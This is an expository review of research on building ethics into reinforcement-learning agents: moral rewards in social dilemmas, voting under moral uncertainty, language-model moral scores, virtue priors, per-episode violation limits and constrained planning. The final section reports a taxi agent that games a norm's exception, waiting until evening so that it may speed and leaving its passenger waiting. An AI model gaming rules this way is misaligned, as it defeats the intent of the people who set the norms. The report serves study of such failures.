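In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 point more whatever the other player does, although both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In the volunteer's dilemma, defecting earns more only against a cooperator, while in the stag hunt it earns more only against a defector, so a player has reason to defect only if it distrusts the other player.

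Let R be the agent's own payoff and R′ the other player's. Tennant and colleagues gave their agents the following rewards:

- Selfish: R
- Utilitarian: R + R′
- Deontological: −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0
- Equality: 1 − |R − R′| / (R + R′)
- Kindness: 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0
- Mixed: half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating

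The last three represent virtues. These rewards replace the payoff instead of adding to it, so the moral agents have no separate task reward and no ethics weight. The table shows the value of each reward for one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the agent's own move listed first. The values apply when the other player cooperated in the previous round.

| Moves | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
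|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 5 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 4 | −5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian agent earns 1 point more by cooperating, whatever the other player does. It cooperates even with a defector, because its own payoff falls by 1 point and the defector's rises by 2. The total doesn't depend on how the points are divided. If exploiting a cooperator gave the exploiter 9 points instead of 4, the total would be 10, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation, and a utilitarian agent would exploit its partner. Critics of consequentialism have long objected that it can justify sacrificing a few people to benefit the rest. None of the three games tests this objection, because cooperating gives the higher total in all of them.

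The deontological reward has one rule, which is not to betray someone who has just cooperated. If the other player defected in the previous round, either move earns 0. A real duty-based theory has many rules and a reason for each, and it may also include a way to resolve conflicts between them.

The equality reward is the same whether two players get 2 points each or 3 points each. In the volunteer's dilemma, players receive the maximum equality reward even when both get 1 point, the worst outcome for either of them.

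Virtue ethics loses the most when it is written as a reward, because it is about why a person acts. The kindness reward is given for a cooperative move, whatever its motive or its effect on anyone, so in practice it is a rule to always cooperate. Tennant and colleagues themselves classify it as a norm. *MoralReason* (2025) tries to include the reasons as well, by training language models with rewards both for the decision that a moral framework favours and for reasoning in that framework's terms. A reward on text can check the reasons a model states, but the model could still reach its decision in some other way.

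### Which agents the selfish agent exploits

Tennant and colleagues tested every pairing of the six agents in all three games. Both players learned by Q-learning and could see the moves of the previous round. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, at first choosing at random and then relying more and more on what they had learned. The researchers repeated this 100 times and recorded how the players behaved at the end. These are the results for the prisoner's dilemma:

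| Pairing | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Selfish with selfish or equality | both defect |
| Selfish with utilitarian, deontological, kindness or mixed | the selfish agent defects and the other cooperates, in every run |
| Any two of utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed | both cooperate, in every run |
| Equality with equality | both defect in half the runs |
| Equality with utilitarian, deontological, kindness or mixed | the equality agent exploits the other in 15–20% of runs |

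A selfish agent gets 4 points per round from each of its four victims, who get 1 each. The equality agent protects itself by defecting too, so both players get 2. The equality agent sometimes exploited cooperative partners because it hadn't finished learning. In longer runs, it slowly converged to full cooperation.

The utilitarian and kindness agents' rewards directly explain why other players can exploit them. Exploitation of the deontological agent is more surprising, because its rule allows it to defect against a defector. Its Q-table starts at 0, and the only penalty is for betraying a cooperator, which the agent can always avoid. The entries for both moves therefore stay at 0 after the other player has defected. Against a player who always defects, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either move, so its cooperation in every run presumably comes from how the program breaks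 ties. If the program broke ties at random, the agent would defect about half the time.

In the volunteer's dilemma, the selfish agent exploited the four cooperative types in 56–57% of runs and cooperated with them in most of the others. In the stag hunt, its exploitation rate was at most 43%. Even that is surprising, because cooperating with a player who always cooperates earns a reward of 5 in the stag hunt, while defecting earns 4. This may be due to the early rounds. Against a player who moves at random, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 on average in these two games, so the selfish agent at first has no clear reason to prefer either, and may learn one or the other by chance. Some of the measured exploitation is therefore probably due to chance during training.

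Tennant and colleagues scored each pair on its total payoff, on how equal the payoffs were and on the payoff of the worse-off player. The equality agent scored lower on equality than the other moral agents in all three games, again because some runs hadn't converged. The best results on all three measures came from pairings among the other four moral agents. Because those four all behaved alike, the experiment can't show whether a utilitarian reward is better or worse than a deontological one. The researchers call their versions of the ethical systems very simplified.

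Combining virtues didn't protect the mixed agent from exploitation. As the table shows, it gets a reward of 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting, because the kindness bonus outweighs the lost equality. With weight β on equality and 1 − β on kindness, defecting against a constant defector gives the higher single-round reward when β is above 0.625. Tennant and colleagues report that only very high values of β made the agent more defensive.

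Experiments with fixed pairs also don't show how cooperative agents can affect a larger group. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), a follow-up with mixed populations, some types of moral agent led selfish ones to cooperate more. Tennant and colleagues later used similar moral rewards to fine-tune a language model.

### When the designer is unsure which theory is right

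Each agent in these games follows one theory, or a fixed mixture of virtues. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) considers a designer who finds several theories plausible. The designer gives each theory a credence, a probability of being right, and the credences add up to 1. The simplest method multiplies each theory's reward by its credence and adds the results.

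Ecoffet and Lehman's test is a gridworld version of the trolley problem. If the agent does nothing, a runaway trolley hits X people. If it steps onto a switch in time, the trolley hits one person on another track instead. The utilitarian reward counts everyone harmed, and the deontological reward counts only harm that the agent causes. They also used a version of the deontological reward that penalizes switching ten times as heavily.

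| Reward | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −X |
| Deontological | −1 | 0 |
| Deontological, multiplied by ten | −10 | 0 |

Suppose X, the number of people on the track, is 5 and each theory has a credence of one half. With the original deontological reward, switching scores −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5, so the agent switches. With the multiplied reward, switching scores −0.5 − 5 = −5.5, so the agent does nothing. At these credences, the agent switches only if X is more than 2 with the original reward, or more than 11 with the multiplied one. X ranged only from 1 to 10 in these experiments, so the agent with the multiplied reward should never switch at even credence.

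Multiplying all of a theory's rewards by ten leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, but when those rewards are added to another theory's, every difference between two acts counts ten times as much. Deontology gives no basis for choosing one scale over another. A designer who weighs ethics rewards against task rewards also has to choose an arbitrary weight, but can raise it until harmful acts no longer increase the total reward. With two moral theories, raising the weight of one in this way overrules the other, which defeats the purpose of giving both a credence.

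Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to be proportional to its credence, whatever the scale of its rewards. They tried two voting methods. In Nash voting, the program trains one agent for each theory. Each agent gets the same budget of votes for an episode and uses it to vote for or against actions. The program multiplies each agent's votes by its theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total.

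Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won in a single trolley problem, even if the other theory had far more at stake, because both representatives spent their whole budget of votes. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the agent didn't know how serious the second would be, the representatives learned to save votes, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

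Nash voting also failed to find a compromise. In the double trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley towards two people or do nothing. For these actions, in order, the utilitarian rewards are −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological rewards are −4, −1 and 0. Switching is nearly the best option for utilitarians and avoids the worst one for deontologists, but apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it.

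The second method, variance voting, comes from moral philosophy, and the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) has a chapter on it. It computes each theory's vote for an action from that theory's Q-values:

vote = credence × (Q − average Q over the available actions) / σ

Here σ measures how widely the theory's Q-values spread across actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters. If a designer multiplies a theory's rewards by ten, both the difference in the numerator and σ become ten times larger, so the vote stays the same. In Ecoffet and Lehman's tests, the agent made the same choices with either deontological reward. Its choices also depended on the stakes and included the compromise when the credences were similar.

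Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added an option that neither theory would choose, a "doomsday" action with a utilitarian reward of −300 and a deontological reward of −10. The agent never took that action, but in many cases it stopped switching and did nothing instead. The table covers a simpler case, in which the agent makes just one decision and X is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. It shows the difference between each theory's scores for switching and for doing nothing when X is 10, after division by σ.

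| Options | Utilitarian lead for switching | Deontological lead for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or do nothing | 9 / 2.6 = 3.5 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| Doomsday added | 9 / 140 = 0.06 | 1 / 4.5 = 0.22 |

When the agent gives both theories equal credence, it switches in the first case and does nothing in the second. The doomsday option makes the utilitarian spread about 54 times as large and the deontological spread only 9 times as large, so the utilitarian vote on whether to switch shrinks more. The programmer could delete an option that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the problem would return if even one theory with a small credence favoured it.

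The other cases in training can distort the vote in the same way. In the one-decision version with two options, an agent with equal credences switches when X is above about 6. If X ranged up to 100 during training, the utilitarian spread would be about 29, and the agent would switch only when X was above 58. It would let the trolley hit 50 people rather than redirect it towards one, because training also included cases with more people in danger.

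Ecoffet and Lehman attribute these trade-offs to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that no deterministic voting system can have all three of these properties: no single voter always decides, the system never picks an option when every voter prefers some other one, and adding an option never makes a previously rejected one win. Variance voting lacks the third property. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting lacks the second, but they don't prove it.

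Following a randomly chosen theory at each step, with probabilities equal to the credences, is risky. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favors pressing a doomsday button, an agent that chooses this way at each of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of pressing it. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Their preferred version is based on proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

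Acting over several steps creates another difficulty. In one environment, a guard protects the large man, so the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. Lying doesn't matter under utilitarianism but is a minor wrong under deontology. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory's values with ordinary Q-learning, the agent often told the lie and then didn't push, which wasn't the best outcome under either theory. Q-learning calculates a theory's values as if the agent will always take the best next action under that theory, so the utilitarian value of lying included the benefit of a push that the deontological values then prevented. Ecoffet and Lehman solved this by using a variant of SARSA.

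They used only one training run for each variant, and Nash voting was often unstable. When training didn't settle, they published the plot they judged most representative of the equilibrium. The failures have clear explanations, so the evidence for them doesn't depend much on the number of runs. The exact credences at which an agent's choice changes are less certain.

### Taking the scores from a language model

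Voting deals with the scale of the rewards, but someone still has to write a reward for each theory. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses a language model for this. A program describes the agent's situation in words and prompts the model to judge it from five points of view: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. For each one, the model outputs a degree of belief that each available action is right.

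The program then combines the five sets of beliefs into a reward B for each action. The agent has already learned its task, and a second round of training uses the reward

r = B − λD

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one. The original task reward no longer appears. Instead, λ controls how strongly the penalty keeps the agent close to the policy that could already do the task.

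The method for combining beliefs comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others. This makes sense for sensors, because the one that differs is probably faulty, but a moral theory that conflicts with four others may be the only one that reveals a problem.

The method also treats agreement as strong evidence. If all five points of view assign a belief of 0.6 to one action and 0.4 to the only alternative, the combination rule multiplies the beliefs and rescales them, so the first action gets 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or about 0.88. This is reasonable for independent sources, but here all five answers come from one language model with different prompts, so they may share a mistake.

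Dubey and colleagues used two environments adapted from Wu and Lin. The milk task had an 8-by-8 grid with 11 babies, five of them crying. A handwritten reward of 1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one gave the best results. Scores from the language model GPT-4o-mini produced nearly perfect ethical behaviour, but the agent didn't always find an ideal path. The model sometimes wrote that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it was wrong, then moved right anyway because the milk was in that direction. Moving up would have brought the robot just as close to the milk. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better.

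The handwritten reward did worse in the driving task, where it gave 400 points for each rescued grandmother and 20 for each step in lane, making a rescue worth 20 steps. The agent rescued the most people but changed lanes excessively and had many collisions. The agent trained on the language model's scores rescued fewer people but balanced its goals better, although it also collided more often than an agent trained only to drive. The result may be due more to this choice of numbers than to handwritten rewards in general. Dubey and colleagues use it to argue that the relative sizes of rewards are difficult to choose by hand in complex tasks.

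The comparison with feedback from people is weaker than it sounds because, as in Wu and Lin's experiments, a program that followed written ethical rules generated the "human" behaviour. Agents trained on the language model's scores did better in the milk task than agents trained on this simulated behaviour, and they rescued more grandmothers in the driving task.

The prompt had a large effect. When Dubey and colleagues asked the model to act as a moral agent without naming a theory, the robot woke more sleeping babies and comforted fewer crying ones. In the driving task, the car stayed in its lane more and made fewer rescues with the consequentialist prompt than with the others, although a consequentialist should care about how many people the car saves. Naming a theory in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's scores follow it. The choice of model also mattered, since the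 robot didn't consistently reach the milk with LLaMA 3.1 70B.

Rewards based on such scores could change with the wording of the prompt. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed language models' ethical verdicts by rewording a question without changing its moral content. Dubey and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0, which reduces random variation between answers to the same prompt but doesn't make answers to differently worded prompts agree.

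Overconfidence is another concern, because the combination method relies on the model's own beliefs to judge how uncertain each point of view is. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note that recent studies have found language models to be overly confident, while people show considerable uncertainty in moral dilemmas. Good benchmark results may not be enough reassurance, because an agent in training can reach situations that nobody chose. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that most check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.

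### Training dispositions instead of scoring acts

Ghasemi and Crowley criticize both of the main ways of building ethics into these agents. They argue that rules written as constraints work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations and don't give the agent lasting habits. They also argue that a single reward combines several values into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them and encourages the agent to exploit the measure. They suggest training virtues instead, as stable dispositions of the policy.

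Ghasemi and Crowley propose that agents learn by observing others whose behaviour is at least partly good, such as people in recorded demonstrations or simple programs that avoid obvious harm. They would give different values separate rewards, so that conflicts between the values stay visible. They also want designers to draw on a wider range of traditions, including Confucian, Daoist and Persian ethics. In the architecture they sketch, a filter blocks forbidden actions, then another component chooses between a virtue policy and a utilitarian one, depending on the context.

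The most concrete part is affinity-based reinforcement learning, an existing method that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend. The designer writes a virtue prior, a policy that shows how a virtuous agent would tend to act. Training then maximises

expected return − λL

where L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of the prior. Other researchers had tested this in a simulated world based on the video game *Papers, Please*. As λ increased, the agent chose the virtuous action more often, until its behaviour approached the prior.

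Such a disposition weakens as the reward for acting against it grows. Suppose a border guard can accept or refuse a bribe worth g points, and the prior probability of refusing is 90%. If the guard refuses with probability p, it earns (1 − p)g from bribes on average and loses λ(p − 0.9)² for departing from the prior. The best value of p is 0.9 − g / (2λ), or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 5, the guard refuses 80% of the time when the bribe is worth 1 point, 40% when it is worth 5 and never when it is worth 9.

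The disposition therefore weakens as the temptation grows, just as a fixed penalty stops protecting a pedestrian once the detour is long enough. Raising λ helps, but then λ works like an ethics weight, and even an enormous λ only gets the guard to refuse 90% of bribes, because the prior accepts one in ten. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that choosing the prior and λ is hard in complex tasks. They also ask whether methods like these can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single scalar reward. Affinity-based learning doesn't avoid this, since its training objective is still one number.

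The results of the proposed tests of whether a disposition persists depend on whether the agent is still learning. If training has stopped and the guard can't observe the size of the bribe, it will behave the same way after the bribe grows, whether or not it is corrupt. If training continues, the larger bribe changes the guard's policy.

Selfish behavior can also be as persistent as moral behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent of Tennant and colleagues defected against all six kinds of partner, so it would pass a test of persistence as easily as the kindness agent, which always cooperated. The equality agent was less consistent, but it was the only moral agent that protected itself against selfish partners. Researchers who want to use such a test to measure kindness must first decide whether a kind agent should keep cooperating with a partner that always exploits it.

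## Experiments that compare fixed penalties with constraints and per-episode limits

A weighted sum gives the same score whether an agent spreads its violations over many episodes or commits them all in a few. In their August 2026 preprint, *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley measured how much this matters for trained agents. They compared four training methods, using the same game, neural network and learning algorithm for each.

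### Three dilemmas in a survival game

The game, Craftax, generates a new world for every episode. The player gathers resources, makes better tools and tries to survive among animals and monsters. The task reward gives points for achievements and for staying healthy. Singh and colleagues added three dilemmas and trained each agent on one of them.

- No Killing. A violation is killing a harmless creature, such as a cow, a bat or a snail. These animals are easy food, but the agent can also eat plants that it grows.
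- Sustainability. Every piece of wood after the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- Proportional Force. A violation is killing a hostile creature that was more than 5 tiles away. Closer kills count as self-defence.

Each violation has an ethics reward of −10. A program called the detector finds violations by comparing the game's state before and after each step.

### Four ways to train the agent

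The fixed-penalty method adds the ethics reward to the task reward without a weight. One version ends the episode at the first violation, another ends it at the fourth, and the last lets the episode continue regardless of violations.

The weighted-sum method uses ethics weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, so the agent loses between 1 and 100 points for a violation. With a weight of 1, the agent's objective is the same as with a fixed penalty that never ends the episode.

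The average constraint replaces the weight with a limit. The designer chooses d, the number of violations allowed per episode on average, and the agent maximises its average task return within that limit. During training, the agent receives

r = r_task − λc

where c is the number of violations in the current step. After each update of the policy, the program adjusts λ:

λ ← λ + η(C − d)

where C is the recent average number of violations per episode and η sets the size of the adjustment. The program also keeps λ between 0 and a maximum. Suppose d is 0.5, η is 0.1 and the agent commits 2 violations per episode. Then λ rises by 0.15 at each update until the agent commits fewer than 0.5, after which it falls again. So λ is an ethics weight that the program finds by itself. This is a standard technique, known as a Lagrangian method.

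The per-episode objective scores each episode as a whole. If R is the episode's task return and v its number of violations, the score is

u = g(v) × R − ρv, with g(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(k + 0.5 − v)))

Here k is the number of violations the designer tolerates. The factor g is close to 1 when v is at most k and close to 0 when v is higher, so an episode with more than k violations loses nearly all its task return. Each violation also subtracts ρ points. The strict version has k = 0 and ρ = 10, and the tolerant versions have k = 1, 2 or 4 and ρ = 1.

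Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill in the first dilemma is worth about 2.5 points of task return. The table compares the weighted sum with the per-episode score for k = 1, assuming that every kill adds 2.5 points to a return of 34.

| Kills in the episode | Task return | Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | Per-episode score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 1 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 35.4 |
| 2 | 39 | 37 | −1.9 |

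Both objectives subtract 1 point for the first kill, which still leaves the agent better off. For the second kill, the weighted sum subtracts another point, while the per-episode score drops by about 37.

A learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, so the program gives the agent the change in u since the previous step as its reward. The agent also observes its task return and ethics penalties so far, because the next kill's effect on its score depends on them. Without discounting, these rewards add up exactly to the episode's score. Singh and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which they estimated shifted the return by up to 3 or 4 points, depending on the dilemma.

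They trained 183 agents, three for each setting, for a billion steps each. Every agent then played in a version of the game where the detector counted violations but did not give penalties or end episodes, for a total of about 2,400 episodes per setting. The researchers did not use the game's own achievement record because it registers each type of creature only once per episode, so an agent that killed five cows would look the same as one that killed one.

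### The averages look the same

Without an ethics reward, the agent had a task return of 37.1 and killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Fixed penalties, the highest ethics weights and the strict per-episode objective all brought the kills close to zero. Each also lowered the return by about 16%, to between 30.9 and 31.9. The average constraint wasn't tested with so few kills, since its tightest limit allowed one kill every two episodes.

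At intermediate settings, the methods also offered about the same trade-off between average return and average violations. Singh and colleagues expected this because both averages come from adding up what happens at each step, and a weighted sum already finds the best trade-offs between two such averages. If another method had done better on this measure, it would only have shown that they had tuned the weighted sum badly.

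An agent that averages zero violations commits none in any episode, so a limit on the average and a limit on each episode can lead to different behaviour only if the designer allows some violations.

### How the violations are spread over episodes

Singh and colleagues therefore picked tolerant agents with similar returns in the No Killing dilemma and compared their worst episodes.

| Training method | Task return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
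|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode objective, k = 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average constraint, d = 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The 13.8% figure reflects the choice of weight more than the weighted-sum method itself. With a weight of 0.1, the agent loses 1 point for each kill but gains about 2.5, for a net gain of about 1.5. A weight above 0.25 would remove this incentive. That agent also earned 1.1 points more than the per-episode agent and committed nearly twice as many violations per step, so on average the two made different trade-offs between return and violations. Another weighted-sum agent, with a return of 32.9, averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes, about the same as the constrained agent. A weighted sum can therefore also avoid very bad episodes, though in this case its return was 1.3 points lower than the per-episode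 agent's.

The comparison with the average constraint is fairer because the returns are almost equal. The difference is small, at 4 episodes in 1,000 compared with 13. Singh and colleagues report that the difference in the worst tenth is statistically significant, but each figure comes from only three trained agents.

To check whether the per-episode agent did better only because it could observe its running totals, they gave a weighted-sum agent the same information. That agent had a return of 32.5 and 1.12 kills in its worst tenth, close to the ordinary weighted-sum agent, which had a return of 32.9. So the extra information alone doesn't seem to explain the per-episode agent's better performance.

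Raising the tolerance k didn't help the per-episode agent. As k rose from 1 to 2 to 4, kills in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 to 2.10, while the return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 to 33.2. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the incentive to kill comes from the first kill. This may also explain why the average constraint did so well here, since an agent that gains little from a second kill has little reason to concentrate its kills in a few episodes.

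The Sustainability results fit this explanation. There the unconstrained agent took about 5 pieces of wood too many per episode, which suggests repeated incentives to break the rule. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the constrained agent. In the worst tenth of episodes, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations and the constrained agent averaged 3.73.

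However, the per-episode agent's two figures are hard to reconcile. If 10% of its episodes had at least two violations, the worst tenth should average at least 2, not 1.14. Averaging over the three trained agents could give 1.14 if one of them committed nearly all the excess violations, and Singh and colleagues mention that one Sustainability run collapsed. The dilemma was also a weak test of the tolerance. A piece of wood was worth about 1.1 points and the objective subtracted 1 point for it, so the agent gained almost nothing by using the violation it was allowed.

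The preprint also seems inconsistent about how often the per-episode agent kills. In one table, the agent killed at least one creature in 48% of No Killing episodes, but in another the figure is 56%. The second table lists 48% for the constrained agent, so the first may show the wrong agent's figure. The published spread of the kill counts and the rate of kills per step also fit 56% slightly better.

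Which agent behaved better depends partly on whether the 56% or the 48% figure is correct. In 1,000 episodes, the constrained agent killed roughly 494 creatures, while the per-episode agent killed about 564 if the figure is 56% and about 484 if it is 48%. The per-episode agent may therefore have killed more creatures in total, even though it kept within its limit more reliably.

Singh and colleagues argue for per-episode limits because good conduct in one episode doesn't restore a creature harmed in another. But good conduct doesn't restore the first creature killed in an episode either, and the objective penalizes that death by only 1 point. A per-episode limit makes more sense for harm that builds up within an episode, such as cutting down a forest, than for harms to separate animals.

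### The rules behind the counts

The third dilemma, Proportional Force, tested very little because the unconstrained agent committed a violation only about 1.4 times in 100,000 steps. The rule is also questionable because it measures only distance. If an archer shoots at the agent from 6 tiles away and the agent shoots back and kills it, the detector counts a violation.

Singh and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate the per-episode score, using comparisons generated with their own rule. On No Killing, agents trained with the network matched the strict handwritten version, with a return of 31.1 against 30.9. Proportional Force revealed a problem with learning the objective from examples. None of its example episodes contained more than one violation, and for some returns the network scored three violations higher than one. The handwritten formula covers any number of violations.

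All four methods and the final evaluation rely on the same handwritten detector. It misses a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's place in the game's memory during the same step. More importantly, it detects only the events its designers chose, so an agent that walled in a cow and left it there would have a perfect record under every method.

The methods differ in which numbers the designer must set in addition to building the detector. A weighted sum requires a penalty for each violation, and setting it requires knowing how much the agent gains from a violation. The average constraint requires only a permitted average number of violations. The per-episode objective requires a permitted number for each episode and a penalty for violations within the episode, and the Sustainability results show that this penalty also depends on how much the agent gains from a violation. All the results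 come from one game, and the researchers leave a comparison with methods that enforce a hard limit to future work.

### Keeping ethics out of the objective

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, argue that designers shouldn't put ethics into the objective, because small changes to an objective can cause large and unpredictable changes in behaviour, and because combining a task and an ethical theory in one objective requires converting between things that may have no common measure.

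Both points apply to the opening gridworld, where a slightly larger penalty changed the robot's route and the reward traded injuries off against extra steps. But constraints can also change behaviour abruptly. If a designer lowers the permitted risk of injury from 1% to 0, the robot may have to take a completely different route. The objection to trading off injuries is harder to answer, although it is weaker when the designer chooses the weight only to rule out violations, and not to say what an injury is worth.

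Svegliato and colleagues do not change the task reward but restrict the policies the agent may choose. A moral principle is a test that classifies every policy as moral or immoral, and the program finds the moral policy with the highest task return. Because the test applies to the whole policy, it can account for later consequences. But a supervisor that checks only the next move would let the gridworld robot take its first step along the short route, since that step harms nobody.

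The program does this with linear programming. For each state s and action a, it uses a number μ(s, a), which is how often the agent is expected to take that action in that state, with later occasions counted for less. The task return is the sum of each μ(s, a) multiplied by its reward. The moral principle is added as a condition on these numbers. In the gridworld, μ would have to be 0 for every move into the occupied cell. The best remaining policy is the detour, however long it is.

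The researchers wrote three such principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory.

- Divine command theory. The designer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have no chance of entering any of them.
- Prima facie duties, which are duties that can conflict with one another. The designer sets a penalty for neglecting each duty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- Virtue ethics. The designer supplies records of a moral person's behaviour, and the policy may only take actions that this person took in the same state.

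They define the price of morality as the largest difference in task return, over all states, between the best policy and the best moral policy. In the gridworld it is 6 points, the loss for a robot that turns back after one step along the short route.

In simulations, a car drove across a city by street, county road and highway, and could go 10 miles per hour below, at or above the speed limit. Forbidding it to exceed the limit caused a 15–20% loss in task performance on the three trips tested. Also forbidding it to drive at the limit among many pedestrians raised the loss to 21–28%. With the duties, the loss fell from 16–24% at the strictest tolerance to 7–19% at the loosest. Using records of a driver who also avoided highways and crowded places raised the loss to 94% on one trip.

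Records of cautious driving reduced performance by exactly as much as the longer list of forbidden states on every trip. This is expected because the cautious driver drives at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is the fastest driving the list allows. The two principles therefore produce the same driving here, although they come from different ethical theories.

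Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car follow a rule. The car could speed in light pedestrian traffic or drive at the speed limit in heavy traffic at most once per trip on average, and it must never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert did this twice, once by changing the reward and once by defining duties. With duties, every policy followed the rule and was as fast as the rule allowed. With changed rewards, most policies either broke the rule or were slower than necessary. Defining duties took 24 minutes on average, and changing the reward took 45.

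This is useful evidence that constraints can be easier to write, but the task suited them because a constraint's tolerance directly expresses a limit of one violation on average. The best policy often has to choose at random to use up such a limit exactly. Under a single reward, a policy that does this can at best tie with policies that don't, so the experts who changed the reward might have failed even with well-chosen numbers. The limit also applies only to the average, so a car that committed ten violations on one trip in ten, and none on the others, would comply.

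Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) write in a follow-up paper, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, that systems that mix task and ethics rewards can't produce guarantees. This is too strong, because ethical embedding guarantees that the best policy is ethical on a known, finite map if the weight on the ethics reward is high enough. Both approaches need a complete model of the environment. The constraint's advantage is that nobody has to calculate a weight, and if no policy satisfies it, the program reports that there is no solution. A weighted sum would still produce a policy in that case, and the designer might not notice that the policy breaks the rule.

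Nashed and colleagues also extend the method to theories that require an agent to consider others individually, such as utilitarianism. A car merging into another lane, for example, might have to minimise everyone's driving time, not just its own. The designer then has to model each affected party's possible situations and how good each one is for that party. The researchers acknowledge that this gives engineers much more work, and that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of parties. But they argue that engineers who have to list everyone affected are less likely to forget someone. A duty to stay in lane, for instance, may protect other drivers but do little for cyclists.

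Constraints therefore remove the need to decide how much task reward can offset an ethical violation, but someone still has to write the ethics by hand. That means choosing the forbidden states, the penalties for neglected duties or the person whose behaviour counts as moral. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that manufacturers state such choices in the user manual, so that a car's owner knows, for example, if its rules consider pedestrians but not wildlife.

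### A taxi that waits until it may speed

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, also separates ethics from the task reward, but its agent learns by trial and error without a model of the environment. The thesis compares the agent to Pinocchio, who does whatever earns a reward, and a program called the judge to Jiminy Cricket, his conscience.

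The judge works with norms that have exceptions. Suppose a taxi stops on the road, which a norm forbids. The taxi company's representative in the program argues that taxis may stop briefly to pick up customers. The police's representative replies that this exception doesn't apply when a parking space is nearby. The judge reports a violation only if the police's argument holds.

Alcaraz advises against subtracting a penalty for violations from the task reward, because if the reward has no upper limit, a large enough gain could always outweigh the penalty. Multiplying the reward by 0 after a violation doesn't work either, because it would raise a negative reward to 0, and a second violation would make no further difference.

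The agent instead keeps two Q-tables, one for the task return and one for the expected number of violations. At each step, it picks the action with the highest task return from those with the fewest expected violations. In the thesis's example below, a customer is waiting near a parking space and the speed limit is 50 km/h.

| Action | Expected task return | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
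| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. With a single reward, the penalty for a violation would have to exceed 40 for the agent to make the same choice.

Alcaraz tested the method on a 10 by 10 grid, where a taxi had to deliver a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping illegally on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi reached its destination without a violation and scored 77 out of a possible 79.

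In a second version, the taxi no longer lost points for the time before it picked up a passenger. The norm against speeding had an exception for taxis that were running late, and a taxi counted as late whenever it carried a passenger in the evening. The taxi learned to wait until evening, pick up its passenger and then drive fast. It got the highest possible score, 140.5, with no violations. That score is consistent with 45 points for the pickup, 100 for the delivery and nine fast steps at −0.5 each. The taxi would have lost 9 points by driving the same steps at normal speed, so it apparently made its passenger wait to gain 4.5 points.

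Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, in which an agent brings about an exception to a norm and then uses it to do what the norm forbids. Keeping violations separate from the task reward didn't prevent this, because the taxi reduced the violations the judge counted to zero. A very large penalty in a weighted sum wouldn't have prevented it either, since the judge had nothing to penalise.

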